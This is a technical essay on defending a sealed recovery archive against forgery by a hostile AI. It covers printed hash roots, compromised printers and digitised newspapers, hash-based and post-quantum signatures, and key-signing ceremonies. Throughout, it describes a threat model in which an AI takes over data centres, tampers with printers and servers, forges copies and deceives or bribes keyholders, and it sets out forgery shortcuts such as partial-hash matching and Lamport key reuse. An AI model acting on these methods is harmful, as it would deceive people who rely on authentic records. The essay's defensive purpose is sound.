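An attacker could not produce the near matches in these experiments for a full 256-bit root. By trying 2^96 different archives, it could make 24 chosen hexadecimal digits match the real root. That many tries would take all of Bitcoin's miners about two and a half years, even if each try took only one hash calculation. About 37 of the other 40 digits would still be wrong, and anyone who read the whole line would soon find one of them.

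People may check only part of a printed hash, which weakens the protection. Each hexadecimal digit represents four bits, so someone who compares only the first eight digits checks 32 bits. A forger would need about 2^32 (4.3 billion) tries to match them.

A Merkle tree reduces the computation needed for those tries. The forger prepares 65,536 versions of the left half of a malicious archive, differing only in a few unused bytes, and calculates the hash at the top of each, then does the same for the right half. Joining every left-hand hash to every right-hand one gives 2^32 possible roots, each of which takes only one more hash calculation. A modern graphics card could calculate them all in about a second.

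Checking the first eight and last eight digits raises the number of tries to about 2^64. Ten thousand graphics cards could make that many tries in a few days, and an AI that had taken over a data centre might have more cards.

Comparing all 64 digits takes only a minute or two, but people who can't do that should roll dice to choose which digits to check. If a forger has matched the first eight and last eight digits, the chance that eight randomly chosen digits all match is about 1 in 16,000. Random checks are much more effective here than on the archive's chunks, because a forged root is wrong in most of its digits.

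### Choosing a format for the root

A 256-bit root can be printed as 64 hexadecimal digits, 78 decimal digits or a list of words. BIP-39, a standard used by Bitcoin wallets, has a list of 2,048 words that each represent 11 bits, so 24 words hold the root plus an 8-bit checksum. No two words on the list start with the same four letters, which helps people read a damaged page. The checksum catches all but about 1 in 256 random errors, but calculating it requires a computer.

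The PGP word list, designed for reading values aloud, has 256 words for even positions and another 256 for odd ones. Each word represents eight bits, so the root takes 32 words. Even-position words have two syllables and odd-position words have three, so a listener can notice if the speaker skips a word or swaps two neighbours.

The 24-word format is probably better for comparing by eye. Dechand and colleagues tested the PGP list against a larger one that needed fewer words. People took an average of 8.7 seconds with the larger list and 13.0 with the PGP list. They also missed fewer forgeries with the larger list, but that difference could have been due to chance.

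Generated sentences produced the fewest missed forgeries, but the people opening the archive would need the exact program and dictionary that turned the root into sentences. A list of 2,048 words fits on a few printed pages, and a person can look words up in it by hand. Hexadecimal needs no list. The makers could print the root in both hexadecimal and words, so readers could check one against the other.

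People in different places may want to compare their copies by telephone or radio. Livsey found that people rejected more genuine matches when comparing by voice than by eye, whether they were comparing words or numbers. A mismatch reported by voice is therefore a reason to read the root again before discarding the archive.

### Misprints

Changing even one byte of an archive changes about 60 of the root's 64 digits. If the printed root differs from the calculated one in only one digit, the cause is almost certainly a misprint or a reading error, because an attacker would need around 2^246 tries to produce a different archive whose root came that close. An AI might blame a mismatch on a newspaper misprint, but a misprint can't account for 60 wrong digits.

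The makers can add an error-detecting code to remove most of the remaining doubt. Guardtime's newspaper codes include a 32-bit checksum, which would miss about one random error in four billion. Someone without a trusted computer needs a method that works by hand. The makers could arrange the 64 digits in an eight-by-eight grid and print 16 check digits, each the last hexadecimal digit of the sum of one row or column. If one digit in the grid is wrong, one row and one column won't match their check digits. The error is where they cross, and the size of the discrepancy gives the correct digit.

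Like the CRC64 checksums on Piql's film, these codes detect accidents, not forgeries.

### Compromised printers

Printing the root on paper protects it only from later changes. Before it is printed, the root passes through the computer that calculates it, the newspaper's layout system and the machine that makes the printing plates. An AI that had compromised any of them could substitute the root of a forged archive.

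Ordinary office equipment has made such substitutions by accident. In 2013, the computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that some Xerox machines were changing digits in scanned documents, for instance turning a 6 into an 8. The compression software had replaced some image fragments with others it matched as similar. The wrong digits were sharp, so the pages looked normal.

The makers can defend against this while they are still around to recognise the correct root. Several teams should calculate it from separate copies of the archive, on unrelated computers, and write it down by hand before anyone sends it to a printer. They should then buy the newspaper from ordinary shops in several cities and compare the printed root with their notes. If they find an error, they can print a correction in the next issue.

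Using several independent printers also helps, especially if one sets the type by hand or uses a mechanical typewriter. If an AI compromised one company's equipment to change the root, that company's page would disagree with the others. But if all the printers got the root from the same compromised computer, their pages would agree on the wrong value, so calculating the root independently matters more than using separate presses.

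### Forged pages

A convincing sheet with a false root is easy to print, but an AI would need a person or robot to put it where people would look for the real one. If the makers had distributed thousands of copies, the AI would have to replace many of them.

People can choose at random which printed copies to consult. If forgers have replaced a tenth of the copies, the chance that five randomly chosen ones are all forged is 1 in 100,000. If they have replaced half, it is 1 in 32. Haber and Stornetta relied on the same arithmetic in a second timestamping scheme, which used the document's hash to select witnesses at random so that a forger couldn't choose only accomplices. People should select the locations of paper copies with dice, because an AI might recommend a library whose copy it had already replaced. One genuine copy is enough to expose a disagreement, but people then have to work out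 which root is right.

A newspaper is harder to forge than a loose sheet because the forger must also reproduce the dated news and advertisements around the notice and everything on the other side of the sheet. In a library's bound volume, the forger would also have to replace the page without damaging the binding, as with the laboratory notebook. A recovery team can also compare the rest of the page with copies of the same issue from elsewhere.

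### Digitised newspapers and library deposit

Many people would look up an old newspaper online and see a scan stored on someone's server. An AI with access to that server could change the few dozen characters of the hash in both the image and the searchable text. Any surviving paper copy would still be correct, but it would help only if someone went to look at it, and libraries have often thrown away bound newspapers after copying them. Microfilm is a better substitute than a scan because people can read it with a lamp and a magnifying lens.

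Library deposit makes the originals more likely to survive. In the UK, publishers must send the British Library a copy of every printed publication, and five other libraries can request one. The makers could publish the root and its instructions as a small booklet on acid-free paper, which lasts much longer than newsprint, and send it to national libraries in many countries. Forgers would then have to get into more buildings, but deposit can't correct a root that was already wrong when the booklet was printed.

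People also have to be able to find the booklet. In October 2023, a ransomware attack disabled the British Library's online catalogue for more than two months, and readers couldn't order many of the items kept at its site in Yorkshire, even though the attackers hadn't touched the books. A hostile AI could do the same to many libraries at once, so the makers should include a printed list of the libraries and shelf marks with every copy of the root.

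## Could a hostile AI forge the archive's signature?

A printed root identifies one particular archive and helps only people who can get to a copy of the page. A digital signature can help more people. Someone who has copied onto a card a public key that the makers published years ago can check an archive that arrives today, without finding a library that still has the newspaper. The same key also works for later editions. If the makers add new compilers every year, for example, they can sign each edition's new root with their existing secret key instead of printing and distributing the root again.

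The makers only need to sign the 32-byte root. The people opening the archive calculate the root themselves and check the signature against it. An AI without the secret key would have to work out a valid signature from public information.

### The mathematics of RSA, elliptic-curve and lattice signatures

Every signature scheme relies on a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone has published, infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that any of these calculations is infeasible to reverse.

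RSA, which dates from 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring. The signer multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product n and an exponent e. In a toy version, n is 55 and e is 3. Because the signer knows that 55 is 5 × 11, they can calculate a secret exponent, 27. To sign the number 7, they raise it to the 27th power, divide by 55 and keep the remainder, 28. Anyone can check this by cubing 28 and dividing by 55, which leaves a remainder of 7. A forger has to find a number whose cube leaves the right remainder, and for large keys the best published approach is to factor n. In 2020, researchers used about 2,700 core-years of computing to factor an 829-bit number. RSA keys usually have 2,048 bits or more.

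Elliptic-curve signatures use a rule for adding two points on a curve to get a third. The signer picks a secret number k of about 256 bits, adds k copies of a standard point G, and publishes the result, K, as the public key. Repeated doubling makes this quick, but the best published general method for finding k from K takes about 2^128 steps. To sign a root, the signer picks a fresh random number r, calculates R = rG, and hashes R, K and the root together to get a number c. The signature is R and s = r + ck. Anyone can check that sG equals R + cK, but calculating the right s requires k. In Ed25519, a popular version, the public key is 32 bytes and the signature is 64.

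A large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody is known to have built one big enough, but NIST published standards for replacement signatures in 2024. One of them, ML-DSA, uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The signer chooses two secret lists of small numbers, s and e, and publishes a large table of numbers A and the result t = As + e. The small errors in e prevent anyone from finding s with school algebra, so a forger has to search the grid for a point unusually close to a given one. A signature is another list of small numbers that fits an equation involving A, t and the message. The verifier rejects lists of large numbers, because ones that fit are easy to find. To keep the keys short, ML-DSA builds A from repeating patterns, which might also help an attacker. Cryptographers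 call lattices with such patterns "structured".

### The disclosures of November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased AI model, that attacks some structured-lattice problems. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the result weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA and the related encryption standard ML-KEM, but that Anthropic said it is not a practical break. Independent cryptographers also called the attack impractical (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Anthropic did say that its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), which matters for an archive that people may open in thirty years.

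Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a separate warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive US networks to find and remove several methods that it doesn't approve for them, including some used to sign software. We can't infer from that list what the companies found because, as Matishak and Martin point out, the NSA did not describe any of those methods as broken or weakened.

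On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cleared up initial uncertainty by telling journalists that the agencies did not mean the lattice attack. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid but would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

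In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that some of the cryptography behind internet security is weaker than people had thought. Researchers at the two companies discovered this separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so fixing a programming error would not remove them. The companies say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

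Nobody has publicly named an affected algorithm, and it isn't clear from the statements how much easier an attack has become, so an archive's makers can't use them to tell whether a particular older signature scheme is still sound. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", out of reach of ordinary criminals. That is less reassuring against a hostile AI, which may be as capable as the models that found the weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a hostile AI might find them too.

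An AI that discovered a weakness in the signature scheme after an archive was sealed could use it against the old public key. The makers could not replace the keys people had already copied onto cards, so they have good reason to choose a scheme that depends on as little mathematical structure as possible.

### Lamport's one-time signature

It is possible to build a signature from nothing but a hash function. Leslie Lamport published the simplest method in 1979. To sign a 256-bit root, the makers of an archive would do the following:

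1. They generate 512 random numbers of 256 bits each and arrange them in 256 pairs, one pair for each bit of the root. These numbers are the secret key and take up 16 KiB.
2. They hash every number and publish the 512 hashes. These are the public key, which also takes up 16 KiB.
3. When the archive is ready, they go through its root bit by bit. For a 0 they reveal the first number of the pair, and for a 1 the second. A root that begins 0110 would make them reveal the first, second, second and first numbers of the first four pairs. The 256 revealed numbers are the signature, which takes up 8 KiB.
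4. Anyone with the public key hashes each revealed number and checks that the result matches the published hash for that bit.

An AI that wants to pass off a different archive needs a signature on a different root. For every bit where the two roots differ, it has to supply a number that the makers kept secret. It has only that number's hash, so it has to find a preimage. Two unrelated roots differ in about 128 bits, so it would need about 128 preimages. Even if it somehow found a malicious archive whose root differed in a single bit, it would still need one preimage.

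A 16 KiB public key would fill several printed pages, but the makers can hash all 512 public values together and print only the result. This is 64 hexadecimal digits, the same length as the root. The signature must then include the hashes of the 256 unrevealed numbers, which doubles its size to 16 KiB. Someone checking the signature can calculate the other 256 hashes from the revealed numbers, hash the full set and compare the result with the printed hash.

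### Why a second signature leaks secrets

A Lamport key is safe for only one signature. Suppose the makers sign an archive, discover a mistake in a manual, and sign the corrected archive with the same key. The two roots differ in about 128 bits. The makers have now revealed both numbers of the pair at those positions, so a forger can choose either bit there. The forger's root only has to match the signed roots at the other 128 or so positions, which takes about 2^128 tries.

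That is still infeasible, but the protection weakens quickly with each further signature. After three signatures, only about 64 positions remain fixed, and after four, about 32. A forger could then build 2^32 candidate roots with the tree shortcut described earlier and test them on one graphics card in about a second.

An AI that could choose the second archive would not need a fourth signature. It could search for an archive whose root differs from the first archive's root in about 196 positions instead of 128, leaving only 60 fixed. Finding that archive would take about 2^60 tries, and finding a malicious archive whose root matches the 60 fixed positions would take about as many. Ten thousand graphics cards could do both in less than a day.

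The makers must also avoid reusing the key by accident. This could happen if they rehearse the sealing ceremony with the real key, or if two of their computers calculate different roots and they sign both. They should rehearse with a separate key and agree on a single root before using the real key.

### From one-time keys to LMS and XMSS

Two refinements make Lamport's idea more practical. The first, named after Robert Winternitz, shortens signatures by signing several bits at a time. The signer hashes a secret number 255 times in a row and publishes the final value. To sign a byte with the value 100, the signer reveals the result of the 100th hash. The checker hashes it another 155 times and should get the published value.

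On its own, this scheme would be easy to cheat, because anyone who sees the number for 100 can hash it once more to get the number for 101. The signer therefore also signs a checksum that gets smaller whenever any byte of the message gets larger. To raise a byte from 100 to 101, a forger would have to lower the checksum, which requires reversing a hash in at least one chain. A 256-bit message needs 32 chains and the checksum needs two more, so the signature contains 34 numbers instead of Lamport's 256.

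The other refinement, by Ralph Merkle, lets one short public key cover many one-time keys. Suppose the makers expect to publish 32 editions of the archive. They generate 32 one-time keys and build a Merkle tree with the hashes of the public keys at the bottom. The root of this tree, which is separate from the root of the archive, becomes their long-term public key. They sign the seventh edition with the seventh one-time key and attach its five-hash Merkle path. The checker computes the one-time public key from the signature and follows the path to the long-term key.

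LMS and XMSS are two standard versions of this design. In LMS (RFC 8554), a tree of 32 keys can have a 56-byte public key and 1,292-byte signatures. XMSS (RFC 8391) mixes different random-looking values into each hash. Its security proof assumes less about the hash function, but its signatures are larger, at 2,500 bytes for a tree of 1,024 keys.

Both schemes require the signer to keep an accurate record of which one-time keys they have used. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft of NIST's migration plan, therefore describes them as unsuitable for general use. A company that signs updates every hour and restores its signing computer from yesterday's backup could easily use the same key twice. But the makers of an archive sign perhaps once a year, in front of witnesses, and can cross out each used key on paper.

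### SLH-DSA

NIST's standard SLH-DSA removes the need to record which keys have been used. In the 256s version, the signer has 2^64 keys, and a hash that depends on the message selects one. Two messages are very unlikely to select the same key, and little harm follows if they do. Each key contains 22 small trees of 16,384 secret numbers each, and a signature reveals one number from each tree. To forge a signature, an AI would need a message that selects an already revealed number in every tree. After two signatures with the same key, the chance of this for any one message is 1 in 2^286.

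No signer could build a single Merkle tree over 2^64 keys, so SLH-DSA stacks eight layers of smaller trees, and each tree has 256 one-time keys. Each one-time key signs the root of a tree in the layer below, except in the lowest layer, where the one-time keys sign the keys that sign messages. The signer generates only the trees each signature needs, from a short secret seed. A regenerated tree always has the same root, so the one-time key above it signs the same thing again and reveals nothing new.

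The cost is size. The table gives sizes from the standards, apart from Lamport's original scheme, for which they follow from the steps above.

| Scheme | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes | Safe number of signatures | What the scheme relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 3,072 bits | 384, plus the exponent | 384 | No practical limit | Factoring and a hash |
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | No practical limit | Elliptic curves and a hash |
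| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | No practical limit | Structured lattices and a hash |
| Lamport | 16,384 | 8,192 | 1 | A hash |
| LMS, 32 keys | 56 | 1,292 | 32 | A hash |
| XMSS, 1,024 keys | 68 | 2,500 | 1,024 | A hash |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 2^64 | A hash |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | 2^64 | A hash |

Even the largest signature in the table is negligible in a 1 TiB archive, though large signatures are a nuisance for websites, which send several with every new connection. The makers don't need to print or guard the signature, because a damaged or altered one fails the check, so only the public key has to reach people intact.

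### Signing an archive that is sealed once

If the makers plan only one edition, a single one-time key is enough. They generate it and distribute the public key on paper while they are still collecting the contents. When they seal the archive, they sign the root and can then destroy the secret numbers they haven't revealed. The paper can be in thousands of places before the archive exists, which is impossible with a printed root.

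The security of this signature depends only on its hash function. RSA, Ed25519 and ML-DSA also depend on a hash, because the signer hashes the message before signing it. Anyone who learns to find second preimages for that hash can move an old signature to a new message under any of these schemes. Choosing a hash-based signature therefore adds no new weakness and removes the need to trust factoring, elliptic curves or lattices. No published preimage attack comes close to threatening the full SHA-256.

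The archive still needs the random number that protects it against planted pairs of chunks with the same hash. LMS mixes its own random value into the message before signing, but here the message is the root hash, which would be the same for both versions of the archive, so a signature on one would also be valid for the other.

A small LMS tree is probably a better choice in practice than a single Lamport key, which can safely sign only once. With 32 keys, the makers can correct an error or issue a later edition without printing a new public key. However, a Lamport signature is easier to understand and program from a one-page description, which matters if the people opening the archive have to write the checking program themselves.

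### Combining two kinds of signature

The makers could also sign the root with two unrelated schemes and tell people to accept the archive only if both signatures are valid. A forger would then have to break both schemes. *Hybrid Signature Spectrums*, by Bindel, Hale and colleagues, explains why designers of new systems consider this. By 2023, cryptanalysts had broken 48% of the first-round proposals in NIST's post-quantum competition, and 36% of those that NIST selected for the second round. One signature scheme, Rainbow, reached the final round before Ward Beullens showed in 2022 how to break its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop.

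*Two Signatures, One Certificate* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes RFC 10073, a standard for such pairs that joins ML-DSA with RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme in a single key and signature. It suits a company that wants protection from quantum computers but isn't ready to rely entirely on lattice cryptography. It is a less obvious choice for a recovery archive, because both halves depend on the kind of structured mathematics in which AI models found weaknesses in 2026.

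Pairing a hash-based signature with ML-DSA would be better, because it helps if someone has made a mistake in one signing program or used a one-time key twice. But if SHA-256 fails completely, the ML-DSA signature can't protect an archive whose only root is a SHA-256 hash, since a forger could produce a different archive with the same root. So that breaking SHA-256 alone isn't enough to forge the archive, the makers can sign the SHA-256 and SHA-3 roots together, once with LMS using SHA-256 and once with a version of SLH-DSA that uses SHAKE, a close relative of SHA-3.

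Two signatures protect people only if they require both to be valid. Bindel and colleagues describe a "stripping attack", in which an attacker removes one signature and presents the message to a checker that accepts the other by itself. If either signature is enough, the attacker only has to forge the weaker one, so the archive is less secure than with one good signature. The makers can state in the signed message that it needs two signatures, but a program that checks only one may ignore the statement. Printing the rule beside the public keys is safer.

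A hostile AI might also spread a rumour that one of the schemes has been broken, so that people stop checking that signature. Continuing to check it would do no harm even if the rumour were true, because a genuine archive passes both checks.

The main drawback of adding a second signature is complexity. Moody and colleagues warn in the draft that combined schemes can increase security risks as well as expense. The people opening the archive have to trust two checking programs instead of one, and a bug in either could make them reject a genuine archive. The draft also presents combinations as a temporary step before a second move to post-quantum schemes alone. An archive's makers can't plan on a second move, so they have to decide when they seal the archive whether the extra program is worth having permanently. If they are using a simple hash-based scheme with well-tested software, a second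 signature is useful but not essential. If they have chosen ML-DSA or RSA for some other reason, they should add a hash-based signature.

### NIST's timetable for replacing older signatures

NIST published its final migration plan on 27 October 2026, about a month before the disclosures. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030, which means that people may still use them but must accept some risk. The 2024 draft had proposed this only for the weakest approved keys. NIST will disallow both methods after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

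Sensitive US government systems have less time. A June 2026 executive order requires them to adopt post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). These deadlines don't apply to the makers of a private archive. NIST notes that earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*), so many programs that rely on the older signatures will probably still be in use after 2035.

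Code signing, the practice of signing software so that a device can check it before running it, is the closest match to a recovery archive in NIST's guidance. The final version of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) has a section on it, as the draft did. In the draft, Moody and colleagues single out devices whose signature-checking code nobody can update after manufacture. They say such a device should require quantum-resistant signatures from the start if it might still be in use when large quantum computers exist. A public key printed on paper and a checking program in a vault are just as hard to update.

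The draft is less strict about logins, because a login only has to be secure when it happens. An organisation can keep using RSA for logins until an attack becomes possible, then switch it off. An archive's signature must still be secure when people open the archive, perhaps decades after the makers signed it.

Archives that already carry an RSA or elliptic-curve signature may still be verifiable. If their custodians print a hash of the signature file in a newspaper while the scheme is still secure, the page will show that the signature existed before anyone could have forged it. Custodians who act in 2027 can't be sure that they are in time, since the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 are secret and somebody else may have found them earlier. When they print the hash, they should also add a hash-based signature, first checking the archive against an old printed root if they have one.

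## How can the signing keys be kept out of a hostile AI's reach?

Most known forgers of digital signatures stole a secret key or got the owner's systems to sign for them. Few broke the mathematics behind the signature, as Flame's makers did. The best-known example of a stolen key is Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Researchers who examined it in 2010 found that Windows trusted its drivers because they carried valid signatures from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware companies. The attackers had obtained both companies' secret keys. Nobody has publicly established how, but some researchers suspected a burglary because the companies had offices in the same science park.

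In 2012, Adobe discovered that intruders had got malicious programs signed with its key without stealing the key. Adobe kept the key in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that signs data internally and is designed never to release the key. The intruders took over a server that had permission to request signatures, and the HSM signed what the server sent.

An archive's makers therefore have to stop an AI from copying the key and from getting its own files signed.

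### Where an offline key can leak

An offline key is a secret key that exists only on equipment that never connects to a network, so an AI can't simply copy it over the internet. But the Stuxnet worm reached isolated computers on USB drives, and a key can still leak during generation, backup, use or disposal.

A faulty random number generator can expose a key before anyone uses it. From 2006 to 2008, a mistaken edit to the Debian operating system's cryptographic software left only 32,768 possible keys of each common type and size, few enough for attackers to list. In 2017, researchers showed that security chips made by Infineon, including those in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, produced RSA keys that were much easier to factor than they should have been. An AI that tampered with a generator could make it produce numbers that looked random but that the AI could predict.

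The makers can avoid this by generating a 256-bit seed with dice and calculating all the secret numbers of a hash-based key from it. Two unrelated computers should get the same public key from the same seed. The makers then have to destroy both computers, because both machines held the seed.

Every backup of a signing key gives a hostile AI another copy to steal. The makers of a single-edition archive don't need a backup, because they won't use the secret key again after sealing the archive. If they lose the key before then, they have to generate another and distribute a new public key, which takes a lot of work but is safe.

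During signing, a compromised computer could display one root and sign another. It could also hide the key in the signature. An LMS signature includes a 32-byte random value, just enough to hold an encrypted copy of a 32-byte seed. The AI could read the seed from the published archive without connecting to the computer. To prevent this, the makers can use a fixed rule to calculate this value from the seed and have a second computer make the same signature. The two signatures should match byte for byte.

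The key can also leak from old equipment. Deleting a file from a flash drive may leave copies in its memory chips, so the makers should crush the chips and burn any paper with the seed on it.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, depends on a well-documented offline key. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that software can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that starts with this offline key, called the root key signing key (KSK). ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI).

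PTI keeps the equipment at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and usually holds four signing ceremonies a year. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four different roles to use the key, and nobody may hold two roles. CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes what happens in the room. Together, the two accounts give these steps:

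1. Verisign, the company that signs the root zone's everyday data, sends a file of the public keys it plans to use in the next quarter.
2. At the site, a ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together. Two safe controllers provide access to the HSMs and smart cards.
3. Three of seven Crypto Officers, who come from outside ICANN, PTI and Verisign, unlock safe deposit boxes with their own metal keys. Each box holds a smart card in a tamper-evident bag.
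4. Staff start a laptop from a DVD, which nobody can rewrite, and connect it to an HSM. The three officers' cards activate the HSM.
5. The laptop reads Verisign's file from a USB drive and displays its SHA-256 hash as words from the PGP list. A Verisign representative reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent, and everyone compares them with the screen.
6. If the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign, and staff save the result on a USB drive.

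The participants follow a published script, and witnesses time the steps and initial them. For the August 2026 ceremony, *Root KSK Ceremony 62* from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root zone, provides the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, the logs, and the laptop's operating system with its hash. The hash is on the same website as the operating system, so it is most useful to people who wrote it down earlier.

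IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publicly sets the PIN on every smart card to 11223344, so the protection comes from the safes, bags, metal keys and people.

PTI also keeps encrypted backups at both sites in case the HSMs fail. The key that decrypts them is split into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. Seven Recovery Key Share Holders, also outsiders, keep the shares in different places and prove once a year that they still have them. If staff lose track of a backup while moving a new signing key between sites, IANA treats that signing key as compromised and forbids its use.

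An archive's makers could cheaply copy the ceremony's script, cameras and reading aloud, but they should avoid its weakness. Witnesses can watch people follow the script, but they can't see inside the HSM, which holds the whole key. An HSM with a back door might sign without any officer's card.

### The key change of October 2026

On 11 October 2026, ICANN switched the root zone to a new key, for only the second time since 2010. Staff had generated the key in April 2024 and published its public half in January 2025. At the August 2026 ceremony, they signed fallback data in case they had to return to the old key. Four days after the switch, ICANN announced that it had gone as planned, according to a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN was still assessing reports that the switch had affected some systems.

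ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, and under the schedule in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff will delete it on 29 April.

Replacing a public key is slow even with automatic updates, and keys printed on cards would be even harder to replace. ICANN postponed the first replacement of the DNS root key by a year because it wasn't sure that enough systems had the new key. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that about 3.5% of the DNS servers that announce which keys they trust still list the 2010 key, which ICANN revoked in 2019. PTI also had to abandon a key generated in 2023 because its HSMs had reached the end of their supported life.

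### Three ways to share control

The makers can require several people to cooperate before anyone can sign. They can split one secret key among those people, have them sign jointly without ever assembling the key, or give each person a separate key.

In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into shares. Suppose the secret is 11, and any three of five people should be able to recover it. The makers calculate on a clock with 17 hours, so 17 counts as 0 and 18 as 1. They choose two random numbers, 5 and 2, and give person number *x* the value 11 + 5*x* + 2*x*². The five shares are 1, 12, 10, 12 and 1.

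The first three people recover the secret by calculating 3 × 1 − 3 × 12 + 10 = −23, which is 11 on the 17-hour clock. The first two can work out only that the secret is one more than the third person's share. That share could be any whole number from 0 to 16, so they have learned nothing about the secret's value. Real systems do the same with much larger numbers.

Shamir's method protects a key only while it is stored. To sign, three people have to enter their shares into one machine, which then holds the whole key. The machine that originally split the key also held all of it. An AI that had compromised either machine could sign without the keyholders.

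Threshold signing lets keyholders sign without assembling the key. In the elliptic-curve scheme described earlier, a signature contains *s* = *r* + *ck*, where *k* is the secret key, *r* is a random number and *c* is a hash anyone can calculate. Suppose the first three people hold Shamir shares *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃, and each picks part of *r*. They calculate *r*₁ + 3*ck*₁, *r*₂ − 3*ck*₂ and *r*₃ + *ck*₃ on their own machines. The three results add up to *s*, and the signature can be checked like any other. FROST, specified in RFC 9591 (2024), adds protection against participants who cheat. Keyholders can also generate their shares jointly, so that no machine ever holds the whole key.

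This method suits a system whose checkers accept only one signature, but the keyholders' computers have to exchange messages while they sign, which gives malicious code a route between them. It also relies on simple algebra that hash functions lack, so it is hard to use with hash-based signatures.

In the last and simplest option, five people each generate their own key. The makers print all five public keys with a rule that at least three signatures must be valid. Each keyholder signs the archive's root on separate equipment, and the checker counts the valid signatures.

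For a recovery archive, separate signatures require trusting the least equipment. No machine holds more than one key, so a compromised device can produce only one keyholder's signature, and the devices never have to communicate. The keyholders can also use devices from different manufacturers and sign with a hash-based scheme such as LMS, where three signatures take up less than 4 KB. If five public keys are too much to print on a card, the makers can print one hash of the key list and the rule, and store the list with the archive.

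The checking program has to count distinct keys rather than signatures. In 2020, the developers of The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing software updates securely, fixed a bug that let someone with one key reach the required number of signatures by signing several times.

TUF's "root role" is otherwise a good model. Every program that uses TUF starts with a root file, which lists the public keys for each job and how many of them must sign. The root role's keys sign only new versions of this file, so their holders can keep them offline for months. Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software, gave its root keys to five people at different organisations and required three signatures. If one of them loses a key, the others can sign a new root file without it. A TUF program accepts the new file only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones have signed it.

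An archive's makers can print the equivalent of a root file, but they should be wary of allowing a new list of keys to replace it. An AI that obtained three of the keys could sign a new list containing only its own keys. An archive with a single edition doesn't need a new list.

### How safe is a 3-of-5 rule?

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of obtaining each of the five keys, independently of the others. The chance that it gets exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081. Adding the chances of getting four and five gives about 0.0086 for at least three, compared with 0.1 for a single key.

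The makers could also lose the ability to sign. If each key independently has a 10% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least three, which leaves too few to sign, is also 0.0086. Requiring more signatures reduces the risk of forgery but makes it more likely that the makers will be unable to sign.

| Signatures required, out of 5 | Forgery | Unable to sign | Forgery, if a shared flaw is possible |
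|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.00001 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.00046 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.00046 | 0.081 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 | 0.020 |

The last column assumes that all five keyholders use the same model of device, which has a 2% chance of a flaw that exposes every key. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the risk of forgery rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 0.028. The shared flaw accounts for most of that risk, and requiring five signatures instead of three would still leave a risk of 0.02.

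In 2024, the researcher Thomas Roche showed how someone with physical access to a YubiKey 5, a popular security token, could extract some kinds of secret key from it. The flaw was in a software library from Infineon and had gone unnoticed for 14 years.

If the keyholders used five unrelated devices, each with its own 2% chance of a flaw, the risk would fall to about 0.014, half the risk with identical devices. Buying different brands costs very little, but the devices also have to be unrelated inside, because tokens from different companies may contain the same chip or library.

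### Deceiving, bribing and threatening keyholders

People can share a weakness too. PTI chose its combinations of roles so that the chance of finding a colluding group would be less than one in a million if 5% of its trusted people were dishonest. At that rate, with one administrator and one witness, the chance under the rules for using an HSM is about 1 in 11 million. If 20% were dishonest, it would be about 1 in 1,300. Both figures assume that each person's honesty is independent of the others'. A hostile AI could approach all of them in the same week, with a different story for each, so it isn't safe to assume that only 5% would be dishonest or that their honesty would be independent.

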